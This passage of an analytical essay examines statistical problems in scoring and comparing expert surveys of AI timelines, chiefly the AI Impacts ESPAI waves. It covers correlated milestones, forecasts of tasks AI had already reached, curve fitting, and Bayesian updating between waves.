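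*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent tasks. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 32 ESPAI tasks are worth about eight. Adding tasks of the same kind helps little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is ten here.

When milestones tend to arrive together, totals far from the expected number are more likely. If each of 32 tasks has a 30% chance of arriving by the checkpoint, the expected number is 9.6. A count of 15 is about two standard deviations above that if the tasks are independent, but only about one if the correlation between each pair is 0.1. The correlation among AI milestones is unknown. It is probably high for some pairs, such as two kinds of question answering, and close to zero for others, such as poker and laundry.

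Small lists are weak evidence even without this problem. Mühlbacher, Scoblic and Aldred analysed 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI for Metaculus and found a Brier score of 0.207. They also simulated perfectly calibrated forecasts with the same probabilities, treating the questions as independent, and these scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

When many questions depend on the same cause, a forecaster who gambles on it can also look skilled. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster answering many questions about American politics in 2025 before the 2024 election is decided. If she assumes the same winner in every answer, she gets an excellent score about half the time and a terrible one otherwise. The best score among many forecasters may therefore belong to someone who made one lucky guess. On the 2016 list, a forecaster who bet on language models would have scored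 well on at least five tasks.

### Who chose the list

The people who write a list of milestones also decide how many of them are easy to forecast. Suppose AI Impacts had added 32 nearly impossible tasks in 2016, and the researchers had given each a 1% chance of arriving by the time Levermore scored them. None would have arrived, and the researchers' Brier score would have improved from 0.21 to 0.11, even though they knew no more about the original tasks. The best constant forecast would have scored 0.13, so the researchers would have beaten it clearly instead of barely, as they did on the real list.

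No mix of milestones is neutral. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) tested experts' forecasting skill with four milestones that could plausibly occur within three years. Two of the four were about self-driving cars, so an expert who was wrong about cars would do badly on half the test. Choosing near-term milestones meant the test could be scored sooner, but it left out the distant ones that the survey was mainly about.

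The choice of which questions to score can also affect the result after the forecasts are in. Metaculus disputed a published Brier score of 0.237 for its AI forecasts because that score covered only a small subset of the questions. The score for the full set was 0.207. Question lists compiled afterwards from news reports are especially unreliable because, as Paleka and colleagues point out, journalists mostly report things that happened and seldom report that something unsurprisingly didn't.

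### Three remedies

The simplest remedy for early resolution is Levermore's, which is to score the whole list at one checkpoint and count "not yet" as "no". In the first example, the forecast of 30% within ten years becomes 16% within five. That matches the 16 of 100 milestones reached by then, so the forecaster gets due credit for her accuracy.

Scoring forecasts at a checkpoint requires a forecast for that date. If someone has said only "30% within ten years", the scorer has to guess how the chance is spread over the decade, and a constant yearly chance may be a poor guess for AI. If the yearly chance rises steadily from zero, only about 9 of the 100 milestones arrive by year five. A scorer who assumed a constant yearly chance would expect about 16 and wrongly conclude that the forecasts were too high. Lehmann therefore recommends collecting forecasts for each year from the start. ESPAI's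 three answers per task are a rough version of this.

The scorer can instead use only questions whose deadlines have passed, whatever their outcome. This needs no assumptions about the years in between, and Lehmann had to drop only 35 Metaculus questions to do it. But it doesn't work for questions with no deadline, and it leaves little to score on lists with distant deadlines. It also selects for short forecasts. Half of the forecasts in Hoga and Lehmann's data were for 118 days or less, so they are weak evidence of how well people forecast ten years ahead.

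Even after a deadline has passed, the bias returns if people record successes promptly but leave failures for later. Results can go unrecorded for a long time. Someone who wrote many of Metaculus's AI questions told Dillon that he would resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but he had not done so 18 months later.

Censored scores use the most information from an unfinished list, but they are more sensitive than a checkpoint to how a scorer fits a curve to three answers. The ten-year checkpoint is the safer choice for testing the group on a list like ESPAI's, because it needs no curve under the fixed-years framing. None of the three remedies makes related milestones independent or corrects a lopsided list. To address those problems, a scorer needs results from several lists, written by different people and covering different areas of AI.

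## Forecasts made after the milestone was reached

In the 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace and colleagues kept all the 2016 tasks "regardless of whether the authors would judge them to be already achieved". This kept the team's judgments out of the questionnaire, which is sensible because scorers often disagree about whether a task has been achieved. But some of the answers may therefore be forecasts of milestones that had already been reached.

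### Later dates for tasks AI could already do

Levermore judged that AI could do ten of the tasks by February 2023, including writing simple Python code, playing poker and transcribing speech. The survey respondents predicted future dates for all three. Grace and colleagues show these dates only on charts, but other information in their paper narrows them down.

Among respondents who saw the fixed-probabilities framing, the average wait for a 50% chance of the Python milestone was 2.5 years shorter in 2023 than in 2022, after the most extreme answers were dropped. A wait can't be negative, so the 2022 average must have been at least 2.5 years, which puts the 50% date in early 2025 or later. The 2023 chart lists the milestones in order of their 50% dates, and all three tasks come before building a payment processing website, which respondents expected by 2028.

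| Task | Earliest possible average date, 2022 wave | Position among the 39 tasks, 2023 wave | 50% date, 2023 wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Python code | Early 2025 | 1st | Between October 2023 and 2028 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | Summer 2023 | 5th | Between October 2023 and 2028 |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | Spring 2025 | 7th | Between October 2023 and 2028 |

The poker forecasts are the oddest. In 2016, the median answers gave AI a 90% chance of reaching the poker milestone within five and a half years, or by the end of 2021. Researchers who answered after that date still gave a future date for a 50% chance.

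The order in the chart is reasonable, since the tasks that Levermore judged AI could already do tend to come early. The respondents evidently knew that AI was closer to writing simple Python than to wiring a house, which they put 17 years away. They differed from Levermore about which tasks AI could already do.

However, the survey team's method could only produce future dates, so the fact that every 2023 date is in the future is not evidence of what the respondents believed.

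### No box for "already"

In the 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts asked, "How many years until you think the following AI tasks will be feasible", and provided three blank boxes for each task, one for each probability. There was no option to mark a task as already feasible. A respondent who thought it was could type 0 three times, write a word such as "already", or leave the boxes empty.

Under the fixed-years framing, a researcher who thinks AI has already reached the milestone would naturally answer 100% for ten, twenty and fifty years. A researcher who is certain that AI will reach it in year eight would give the same answers, so nobody can tell from the answers which of the two a researcher believes.

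Some of the task descriptions also contain notes from the time of the first wave. The note on recognising an object after seeing it once begins, "Currently, deep networks often need hundreds of examples", and cites papers from 2015 and 2016. The LEGO task comes with a 2016 result in which a robot joined single large bricks. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 read these same notes, and may have taken them to mean the tasks were still far off. The Python, poker and transcription tasks have no such notes, so the notes can't explain the dates forecast for those tasks.

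### What the processing does to such an answer

The survey team cleaned the answers before fitting curves to them. The preprint by Grace and colleagues gives rules for several kinds of unusual answer, and the table shows how those rules apply to the 2023 wave.

| Entry in a box for years | Published rule | Years used |
|---|---|---|
| "never" or "infinity" | Replace with a very large number | 100,000,000 |
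| 2033 | Treat as a calendar year and subtract 2023 | 10 |
| 2021 | The same rule, if applied literally | −2 |
| "<20" | Keep the number | 20 |
| "already" | Remove, unless the meaning is unambiguous | None, or possibly 0 |
| 0 | None given | Unclear |

The rules kept respondents who typed "never" but may have excluded those who typed "already". The later journal version adds counts of the excluded answers but still has no rule for "already" or for zero years. The team did handle zeros elsewhere. When three respondents said that their field had made no progress towards human-level ability, the team replaced their zeros with about one billionth to avoid dividing by zero.

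Exclusions probably don't explain much. In 2023, the team removed 116 of the 17,793 answers across all the milestone questions because they lacked a numeric year or probability. Even if all 116 had been "already" for one of Levermore's ten tasks, they would have made up less than 5% of the roughly 2,500 answers on those tasks. The team also removed 568 incomplete answers, and some of those people may have left the boxes blank because the question made no sense to them.

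The zeros that stayed in the data are a bigger problem. The gamma curve starts at the date of the survey with a probability of 0%, and no choice of its two parameters can change that. Suppose a respondent types 0, 0 and 0, meaning that the chance is already at least 90%. Every gamma curve gives 0% at that point, so the total squared error is always

0.1² + 0.5² + 0.9² = 1.07

All gamma curves fit this answer equally badly, so the curve the software returns depends on where its search started. Replacing the zeros with a tiny number makes the best curve pass 50% almost immediately, but the answer still doesn't determine when the curve covers the other half. The more flexible curves that Adamczewski recommends don't help either, because a continuous curve can't pass through 10%, 50% and 90% at the same moment.

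If a respondent answers a fixed-years question with 100%, 100% and 100%, any gamma curve with nearly all its probability before year ten fits almost perfectly, whether its midpoint is next week or year six. The fitted curve could therefore put the milestone several years away even if the respondent meant that it had already been reached.

A scorer could avoid both problems by representing "already" as a jump at the survey date. If a share *a* of the respondents say the task is already feasible, and the others have an average curve *G*(*t*), the combined forecast is

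*F*(*t*) = *a* + (1 − *a*) *G*(*t*)

Suppose 40% of respondents say the milestone has already been reached, while the rest give a median of ten years and a constant yearly chance of reaching it. The combined forecast starts at 40% and reaches 50% after 2.6 years. If the scorer drops the respondents who said "already", the forecast takes ten years to reach 50%. If more than half the respondents say "already", the 50% date should also be "already", but a mean of gamma curves cannot show this.

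A published date of 2025 could therefore come from researchers who nearly all expected the milestone that year, or from a group split between "already" and "not for a decade". AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) makes the anonymised answers public, so anyone can check how many respondents typed 0. Looking at the raw answers before fitting any curve is the easiest way to find out how much of the puzzle comes from how the answers were processed.

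### Why a researcher might give a later date

The processing can't fully explain these forecasts, because the 2022 wave's lower bounds for Python and transcription, 2.5 and 2.7 years, come directly from respondents' numbers, without a fitted curve. Many of these researchers must have entered a number well above zero.

The respondents may have read the task more strictly than Levermore did, as Stein-Perlman did when he excluded models trained on public code from the Python task. A respondent who agreed with Stein-Perlman could have known exactly what language models could do and still have answered "five years". A survey could test this by showing respondents a system's output, with a note on how its makers trained it, and asking whether the system meets the task description. Respondents who read the task strictly would say no and explain why.

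Other respondents may not have known about the achievement. AI Impacts assigned the tasks at random, so a specialist in medical imaging might have had to forecast when AI would win at poker. The team estimated that the whole survey took a median of 16 minutes, which leaves little time for looking things up. If ignorance is the cause, specialists should give earlier dates than other researchers. AI Impacts asked some respondents which area they had worked in longest, but with about 250 answers per task, few of those on transcription would have come from speech researchers. The paper compares people who had published at the two original conferences with those who had published only at the four new venues. Their 50% dates differed by about five months for Python, six months for poker and two weeks for transcription. This is only weak evidence against ignorance, since all six venues cover many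 areas of AI.

AI Impacts could learn more by describing a recent system to a random half of the respondents before asking everyone for a date. If that half gave much earlier dates, the other half probably hadn't known about the system.

A researcher may also know about a system but doubt that it is reliable. The description of the sorting task gives no success rate, so researchers could disagree about whether a model that writes a correct program nine times out of ten has met it. The StarCraft task requires success in at least half of all games, and the theorem-proving task requires a system to succeed "routinely". A survey could ask for separate dates for success in 50% and 99% of attempts. If doubts about reliability explain the late dates, respondents should say that systems have already reached 50% and put only 99% in the future.

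Finally, people may have inferred from the question that the answer couldn't be zero. "How many years until" suggests that some years remain, so a respondent who thought AI could already write simple Python might have wondered what she had missed and entered 1 or 2. To test this, AI Impacts could add an "already feasible" box for a random half of the sample. If a large share of that half ticked it, and the half without the box mostly gave small numbers, the wording would explain those small numbers.

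Each explanation affects the survey's other forecasts differently. If respondents read the tasks strictly, their dates for unreached milestones may be sound, but for harder tasks than a scorer would assume. If they didn't know what AI could already do, their dates for the other tasks are probably too late as well. If the wording pushed them away from answering zero, the error is mostly limited to tasks that were already feasible or nearly so.

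### Leaving the answers out

The simplest treatment is to exclude any milestone that AI had reached before the survey, because a prediction made after the event is not a forecast. Forecasting platforms do something similar when they close a question retroactively. If an event happens while a question is open, people who hear the news first can raise their forecasts to 99% before the platform settles the question. The platform can then move the closing time back to just before the event, so only earlier forecasts count.

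Scoring forecasts made after a milestone was reached can make a fast reader of the news look like a good forecaster. Suppose a platform averages each person's daily Brier scores. A forecaster says 30% for 60 days, the event happens, and she says 99% for the ten days until the platform settles the question. Her average improves from 0.49 to 0.42 only because of the forecasts she made after the event.

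The platform has to decide whether to exclude all forecasts made after the milestone was reached or only those made after the first public news of it. For AI milestones these dates can be months apart, as they were for GPT-4's score on MMLU. Using the date of the result would remove insiders' advantage, but would also discard months of honest forecasts by people who could not have known. Using the date of the announcement keeps those forecasts, but relies on insiders to abstain, as one did in the 2022 tournament.

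Retroactive closing also changes what a forecaster should say if she isn't sure whether the event has happened. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that a lab has already reached a milestone, and a 50% chance that one will within five years if none has yet. She then believes there is a 90% chance that a lab will have reached it by year five. But if her forecast won't be scored when the milestone has already been reached, her best answer is 50%, because she is scored only in the cases where it hasn't.

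For a survey, exclusion means that neither a researcher who answered 0 nor one who answered 20 is scored, so nobody is rewarded for knowing the state of the art. Exclusion also depends on disputed verdicts, and under ESPAI's definition of feasibility it covers more tasks than it first appears to. GPT-4, for example, came out less than a year after the 2022 wave. If Levermore was right that it met the standard for the history essay, that task was already feasible when respondents forecast it. A scorer who excludes feasible tasks should exclude that one too, although no public system could do it at the time.

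### Scoring a judgement about the present

A scorer can instead treat the answer as a judgement about what AI can do now. If a respondent gives a probability *a* that the task is already feasible, and the scorer judges that it is, the respondent's Brier score is (*a* − 1)². This is a fair test of knowledge, but ESPAI respondents never gave that probability. Taking it from the gamma curve would be unfair, because the curve puts it at 0% for every respondent, so they would all get the worst possible score of 1.

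The closest forecast the respondents gave is for a later checkpoint. A milestone reached before the survey also counts as reached at every later checkpoint, so a scorer can score its ten-year forecasts from 2023 without waiting until 2033. The result depends heavily on the checkpoint. For example, if a respondent gives a median of three years for a task that is already feasible, and the yearly chance is constant, the forecast implies a probability of about 21% within one year and 90% within ten.

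| Checkpoint | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 21% | 0.63 |
| 3 years | 50% | 0.25 |
| 10 years | 90% | 0.01 |

A forecaster who doesn't realize that AI can already do a task may score badly on it at the one-year checkpoint, but the mistake hardly affects her score at the ten-year checkpoint. By then, tasks that AI could already do are easy to score well on. If ten such tasks score 0.01 each, where lower is better, and 22 tasks that AI could not yet do score 0.20 each, the average is 0.14, which makes the forecasters look much better at forecasting than they are. A scorer who keeps the ten tasks should report them separately.

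For answers given as dates, the scorer can use the pinball loss by setting the arrival date to the day of the survey, and doesn't need a curve. Answers of 0, 0 and 0 years then lose nothing, while answers of 1, 3 and 6 years lose 0.9 + 1.5 + 0.6 = 3.0. This rewards respondents who recognised that the task was already feasible. But a respondent who read the description more strictly than the scorer also loses points, even if she knew about every relevant system.

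### Scoring the stricter reading

The remaining option is to assume that the respondent meant something harder than what AI had already done. If she answered "five years" for the Python milestone because she was thinking of a system that had never seen a quicksort program, the scorer waits until someone builds such a system and compares her predicted date with the actual one. This evaluates her forecast without penalizing her for interpreting the milestone's wording differently.

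It is hard to find out what a respondent meant. In 2022, AI Impacts invited comments on how people had interpreted the HLMI questions, and a similar comment on a task could show how one respondent had read it. Without one, the scorer has to guess, and can defend almost any late date by imagining a strict enough reading. A respondent who hadn't heard of language models would get the same benefit of the doubt as one who had studied them closely.

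A scorer can limit this by writing down one strict version of the task before looking at the answers, and applying it to everyone. For the Python milestone, it might require that the training data contain no sorting programs. The strict version is then a separate milestone and has to be judged separately, and respondents who read the task loosely will appear to have expected it too soon. Reporting results for both versions shows how much the group's record depends on the reading, but not which respondents used which reading.

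## Comparing waves of a survey that keeps, drops or adds milestones

AI Impacts has asked about the same tasks in several survey waves, so readers can check whether researchers have come to expect AI sooner. The published comparisons seem to conflict. Grace and colleagues found that between 2022 and 2023 the expected dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. But when they compared the later waves with 2016, the dates had moved earlier for only 3 of 18 tasks and later for 15. It looks as if researchers lost confidence in AI during six years of rapid progress and then regained some of it in the next fifteen months.

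The number 18 is puzzling because the 2016 survey had 32 tasks. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues write that the later waves repeated all of them with only minor edits, so a full comparison should cover 32. In the journal version, they refer to "the 18 tasks asked in 2016" without explaining the number. Perhaps they compared only tasks with unchanged wording, but that would mean AI Impacts edited the other 14, which is a lot for "minor edits". Zhang and colleagues also reused 18 of the 2016 tasks in their 2019 survey, though that may be a coincidence.

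If the dates for all 14 missing tasks had moved earlier, the total would be 17 earlier and 15 later, so the comparison with 2016 supports only the claim that many dates moved later. Even that doesn't show that researchers expected slower progress, because a date can move later when nobody has changed their mind.

### A reached task whose date keeps moving

Suppose AI can already do a task, but respondents still answer "two years" in both 2022 and 2023, perhaps because they read the description strictly or haven't heard of the achievement. The two waves were about fifteen months apart, so the forecast date moves from mid-2024 to late 2025. Between 2016 and 2022, repeating the answer would have moved the date by six years.

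This probably happened with poker. The 50% date moved from mid-2019 in the 2016 wave to summer 2023 or later in the 2022 wave, although Levermore judged that AI had already reached the milestone by early 2023. (One figure is a median and the other an average, so the size of the shift is approximate.)

The effect was weaker between 2022 and 2023. The average waits for Python and transcription fell by 2.5 and 2.7 years, about twice the time between the waves, so their forecast dates moved more than a year earlier. The wait for poker fell by only about a year, so its date hardly moved.

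Waits and dates can give different impressions of the same answers. Portfolio reports that the wait for a 50% chance of HLMI shrank by 27 years, from 45 in the 2016 wave to 18 in the 2024 wave. The date moved only 19 years earlier, from 2061 to 2042. The other eight years are the time between the surveys.

### How a consistent forecaster's dates move

Dates for unreached tasks should move later too, unless the forecaster has had encouraging news. In 2016, the median answers for assembling any LEGO set were 5, 10 and 15 years, with the 50% date in 2026. Suppose a forecaster gave those answers and, by mid-2022, has learned only that no system can do the task yet. Linear interpolation between her answers gives an 18% chance that a system would be able to do the task within those six years. She now has to spread that 18% over the remaining dates.

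As before, let *F*(*t*) be her original probability of arrival within *t* years. If the milestone has not arrived by year *s*, her updated probability of arrival by a later year *t* is

[*F*(*t*) − *F*(*s*)] / [1 − *F*(*s*)]

The numerator is the chance she originally gave to the period between *s* and *t*. Dividing by the chance she gave to everything after *s* makes the remaining probabilities add up to 100%.

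Her new median is the date at which this fraction equals one half. At that date, the original curve reaches *F*(*s*) plus half of the remaining probability, here 0.18 + 0.41 = 0.59. It reaches 0.59 at 11.1 years, so her median moves from 2026 to 2027. If she still says 2026, she has become more optimistic about LEGO robots since 2016.

The updated date is never earlier than the original one. Multiplying *F*(*s*) by a probability cannot make it larger, so the fraction is at most *F*(*t*), and she reaches each level of confidence on the same date as before or later. The table applies the formula to several sets of median answers from 2016, assuming each task was still unreached in mid-2022.

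| Task | Answers in 2016 (years) | Chance of arrival by mid-2022 | Original 50% date | Updated 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble any LEGO set | 5, 10, 15 | 18% | 2026 | 2027 |
| High-school history essay | 2, 7, 15 | 42% | 2023 | 2027 |
| Simple Python code, read strictly | 3, 10, 20 | 27% | 2026 | 2029 |
| Theorems for top journals | 10, 50, 90 | 6% | 2066 | 2069 |
| Angry Birds | 2, 4, 6 | 90% | 2020 | Depends on the last 10% |

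The history essay's date moves by four years because the forecaster had given AI a good chance of writing one by 2022. For Angry Birds, the formula relies entirely on the last 10% of the forecast's probability, which nobody asked about. If that 10% lies just after year six, the new median could be less than a year away, but if most of it means "never", there is no new median.

How far a median date moves also depends on whether the yearly chance of arrival changes. If the chance is constant, the median moves by the amount of time that has passed. It moves less if the chance rises over the years, as in the LEGO forecast, and can move more if the chance falls.

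The same arithmetic applies to Metaculus's question on "weakly general AI", which requires one system to pass four tests. Suppose the median forecast is mid-2027 in mid-2025, and mid-2028 a year later. With a constant yearly chance, a forecaster who expected a two-year wait in 2025 should still expect a two-year wait in 2026. The later median, which a headline might report as AGI slipping by a year, would then reflect only the fact that no system had passed the tests in the meantime. If the median had stayed at mid-2027, forecasters would have become more confident of an early arrival.

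These later dates don't mean that the original forecasts were too early. If 100 milestones all had the LEGO forecast and it was well calibrated, 18 would arrive by 2022. The other 82 would each have a 39% chance of arriving by 2026, adding 32 for the forecast total of 50. The early arrivals balance the later dates for the remaining milestones. A survey that asks about reached tasks as if they were still to come can lose this balance, because respondents may move the dates for those tasks later too.

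### The published shifts against the updated curve

A new wave's forecasts should therefore be compared with what the old wave's forecasts would have become if only time had passed. If AI has not reached a task and respondents have had no other news, the forecast date for that task should move later. It is therefore unsurprising that the dates for 15 of 18 tasks have moved later since 2016. The three that moved earlier are clearer evidence that something else changed, since passing time alone can't explain them.

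The shift from 2022 to 2023 looks larger on this comparison. The LEGO forecaster's median would have moved about seven months later between those waves, or fifteen months later if the yearly chance of reaching the milestone were constant. If that range is typical of the list, the average shift of one year earlier represents a change in expectations of roughly one and a half to two and a quarter years.

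That estimate is uncertain because the tasks' dates moved by very different amounts. Grace and colleagues give the shift a standard deviation of 2.0 years and a standard error of 0.18, but for 32 independent tasks a standard deviation of 2.0 implies a standard error of 0.35. If each pair of tasks had a correlation of 0.1, the 32 tasks would be equivalent to about eight independent ones, and the standard error would rise to about 0.7. The average shift would then be less than one and a half standard errors from zero, and even a shift clearly above zero would not be enough to show that researchers became more optimistic.

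The larger events, HLMI and the full automation of labour, allow a cleaner test because no one claims that AI had already reached them. The table gives the aggregate dates for a 50% chance of each.

| Wave | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

If each milestone had a constant yearly chance of being reached, both forecast dates should have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022, to 2067 for HLMI and 2142 for full automation. The HLMI date instead moved a year earlier, which made it about seven years earlier than expected. The full automation date moved 28 years later, 22 more than expected. Respondents became more optimistic about HLMI and more pessimistic about full automation, although the two events are very similar. A reader who had seen only one of the questions could have drawn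 a confident but misleading conclusion.

The survey's forecast dates for surgeons, retail salespeople and truck drivers were later in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016, but the date for AI researchers was earlier. Of the survey's four occupations, the shift for AI researchers is the most informative because it goes against the usual drift toward later dates.

#### Updating a group

A scorer who updates a group's forecast must update either the average curve or each person's curve. Suppose a survey has two respondents who each expect a constant yearly chance, one with a median of 3 years and the other with a median of 30. Their average curve reaches 50% after 7.8 years. After six years the milestone hasn't arrived, and both repeat their old answers, as a constant yearly chance implies they should. The new average again reaches 50% after 7.8 years, so the group's date has moved back by six years.

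Updating the average curve directly gives a very different result. The first respondent had given the milestone a 75% chance of arriving within six years, and the second only 13%. Because the milestone didn't arrive in that time, the formula gives the second respondent much more weight, and the updated curve reaches 50% after another 19.3 years.

That second calculation is right for someone who adopted the group's curve as her own forecast, but wrong for predicting the next wave, because AI Impacts gives the optimist and the pessimist equal weight again. If a scorer used it here, a survey in which neither person changed their mind would appear to show a speed-up of more than eleven years. To compare waves, the scorer should update each respondent's curve before averaging them. This is possible for the 2023 wave because AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers. The updates in the task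 table above use median answers, so they show the direction and rough size of the effect, not the exact dates the next wave should have produced.

### Keeping, dropping and replacing tasks

Survey designers can drop tasks that AI has already reached, but the average wait then covers a different set of tasks. Suppose a list has five tasks with median waits of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 years. Their average is 7.6 years. If the designers drop the first two because AI has reached them, the average of the other three is 11.7 years. The expected wait seems to have grown by about four years because AI reached the two tasks with the shortest waits.

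An analyst can prevent that jump by removing the same two tasks from the older results. The average is then 11.7 years in both waves unless respondents' answers have changed. But the remaining tasks were selected because they did not arrive early, and a consistent forecaster would have moved their dates later. Matching the lists prevents the jump but does not correct for this selection, so the analyst still needs the updated curve.

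Designers can also replace reached tasks with harder ones. This keeps the survey useful for measuring current expectations, and respondents spend their time on questions that are still open. But raw averages from the old and new lists are not comparable. In the 2023 wave, respondents gave at least even odds of being feasible within ten years to 33 of all 39 tasks (85%), but to 30 of the 32 repeated tasks (94%). Four of the six tasks they expected to take longer were new: wiring a house, writing a machine learning paper, replicating one, and solving a famous open problem in mathematics. Comparing 85% with an earlier wave's share would have made respondents look more pessimistic than they were, which is presumably why Grace and colleagues calculated the one-year shift from the repeated tasks alone.

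If a new list shares some tasks with the old one, analysts can link the two as statisticians link price indices when shops stop selling a product. Suppose respondents expected the four tasks on the old list 2, 4, 10 and 20 years after 2022. The next wave drops the first two tasks and adds two that respondents expect 15 and 30 years after 2022. Forecasts for the two shared tasks move from 10 to 9 years and from 20 to 17. The average for the whole list rises from 9 to 17.75 years, but the shared tasks move an average of two years earlier. The analyst reports the two-year shift and uses the whole new list as the starting point for the next comparison.

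Linking assumes that forecasts for the shared tasks moved as forecasts for the others would have. That is doubtful if, for example, most of the shared tasks involve robots and most of the discarded ones involved language. Each replacement also adds a little error, so after several rounds the linked series may be a poor guide to forecasts for the original list. Designers can limit both problems by sharing many tasks between waves and choosing them from every area on the list.

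#### The case for keeping every task

AI Impacts kept all its old tasks. Levermore had judged that about ten of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey had already been reached, so roughly a quarter of the task answers may have been about past events, and those answers are hard to interpret.

There are still good reasons to keep reached tasks in the survey. To drop them, the survey team would have had to decide which tasks had been reached, and given the disputes over Levermore's verdicts, it could have defended dropping as few as seven or as many as thirteen. Wrongly dropping a task would be permanent, because nobody can go back and survey researchers in 2023. If a task is kept, an analyst who disagrees with keeping it can leave its answers out.

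Keeping the tasks also preserves the mix of easy and hard ones that respondents see. If AI Impacts removed the easy tasks, seeing a harder set might change how respondents answered the rest. The effect may be small, but keeping the list unchanged avoids the need to estimate it.

The better remedy is to keep the full questionnaire and split the results. By the early 2023 verdicts, seven of the 32 repeated tasks had been reached, six were in dispute and 19 were unreached. For the reached tasks, analysts could report how many respondents gave a wait close to zero, since a change in the average date is hard to interpret. For the unreached tasks, they could compare the new dates with the updated curve. The disputed tasks belong in a separate group, so readers can add them to either of the other two and see whether the conclusion changes.

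If AI becomes able to do a task between two waves, the analyst should score the older forecast and leave the task out of the average shift. This applies to the history essay, which Alexander judged that AI learned to write to the required standard in 2023. In mid-2022, a consistent forecaster would have given 2027 as the date for it. An analyst would learn less from comparing that date with an answer from October 2023 than from checking both against what happened.

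A single average can hide large differences between these groups. Suppose ten reached tasks each moved fifteen months later because respondents repeated their old answers, and the other 22 each moved two years earlier. The average for all 32 would be about one year earlier, as published, even though no task moved by that amount. The falling waits for Python and transcription show that the real pattern was less tidy, but the groups would have to be reported separately to show how far it differed from this example.

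### Other things that changed between the waves

The minor edits to task descriptions between 2016 and 2022 may have kept respondents from relying on outdated information, but they may also have changed how hard some tasks sound. A survey team can measure the effect of new wording by giving the old wording to a random half of the respondents and the new wording to the rest. Without such a test, it's hard to tell whether forecasts changed because of the wording or because opinions changed.

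The sample also changed, because AI Impacts invited authors from four more venues in 2023. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the old and new venues had similar opinions overall, but the two groups' dates for the Python and poker milestones differed by five or six months, about half the average shift between the waves. An analyst can check whether the added venues affected the comparison by recalculating the 2023 results using only respondents from the original two conferences.

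The mix of respondents can also change even if the invitations don't. In each of the first three waves, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI much sooner than those with degrees from North America. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues reported a difference of 11 years between Asia and everywhere else in 2023. If the share of respondents educated in Asia rose by ten percentage points, the average date could move about a year earlier even if every group's opinion stayed the same. Reweighting each wave to the same mix of backgrounds would remove this effect.

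Chance matters more in the early waves because fewer people answered each question. Only 36 people answered the Python question in 2016, compared with about 250 per task in 2023. If individual answers had a standard deviation of ten years, the standard error of the average would be 1.7 years with 36 answers and about 0.6 years with 250. So a task's date could easily move by a year between 2016 and a later wave just because different people saw the question. But chance moves dates in both directions, so it alone is unlikely to move 15 of 18 dates later.

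#### Code and averages

Changes in the analysis can also move a date. AI Impacts first published 2059 as the 2022 respondents' date for a 50% chance of HLMI. After small changes to the code and better data cleaning, the same answers gave 2060. One year is a small correction to a forecast 38 years away, but it halves the change since 2016, from two years to one. Portfolio's series still uses 2059. Published figures may come from different versions of the code, so it is safer to compare waves by running the raw answers from all of them through the same version.

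The method of averaging can matter even more. For the 2016 wave, Grace and colleagues reported median answers of 50, 100 and 200 years for full automation of labour. The average curve for the same wave, which combines both framings, reaches 50% after 120 years, in 2136. Comparing the median from one wave with the average curve from another could therefore show a 20-year shift even if the answers in both waves were identical.

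The share of respondents given each question framing also has to stay the same between waves. In 2023, respondents who named the year for a 50% chance of HLMI put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. If another survey used only one framing, its date could differ from ESPAI's by many years even if both had asked the same researchers. Grace and colleagues tested the change in HLMI dates between 2022 and 2023 within the fixed-probabilities group alone and still found it statistically significant.

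Adamczewski recommends summarising the answers as a range rather than a median year. When he combined the 2023 answers on HLMI and full automation, the experts gave a 20% chance of automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That range shows how uncertain the forecasts are, but a five-year shift in the median could still reflect a real change in opinion. With a large enough sample, a survey can measure a small change in average opinion precisely, even if every respondent is very unsure about the date.

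### Asking the same people again

A survey can avoid changes in the sample by recontacting earlier respondents. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2019 with 49 people who had taken part in the 2016 survey. The group's date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2062 to 2076. If the yearly chance of HLMI were constant, the date would have moved by only about three years, so these researchers seem to have become more pessimistic. But with only 49 people, the change was not statistically significant.

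Recontacting people lets an analyst see who changed their mind. With separate samples, an unchanged average might mean that nobody did, or that half the researchers became more optimistic and the other half more pessimistic. With the same people, the analyst can also apply the updating formula to each person's old answer and compare the result with their new one.

Asking the same people again works less well for ESPAI's narrow tasks, because each respondent saw only four of the 32. If the 49 people had all seen their original four tasks again, each task would have had about six pairs of answers. A useful panel would need far more people or far fewer tasks. The people who agree to answer again may also differ from those who don't, and some may repeat their old answers to seem consistent. A survey team could draw a fresh sample for each wave and also recontact some earlier respondents with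 the same tasks.

News can also arrive in the middle of a wave. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of experts. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best measured system could manage 1.5-hour tasks at that rate. On 8 May, while people were still answering, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its results. People who answered before that date had different information from those who answered after it, so an analyst should record when each answer came in and compare the two groups.

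The panel also forecast the longest task that AI would complete at that success rate by the end of 2026, and the experts' median was 3.4 hours. A survey can repeat that question every year without asking about something AI has already done. But the answers are in hours on a particular benchmark, so they can't replace forecasts of milestones involving laundry or LEGO.

### The 2024 wave and its late publication

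AI Impacts published the fourth wave 21 months after collecting the answers. The title of its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* ends with "sooner than we thought". The results support that description, since the expected date moved five years earlier for HLMI and 18 years earlier for full automation of labour. If the chance of reaching each milestone were the same every year, both dates should have moved about 14 months later between the waves, so expectations moved earlier by slightly more than the published shifts.

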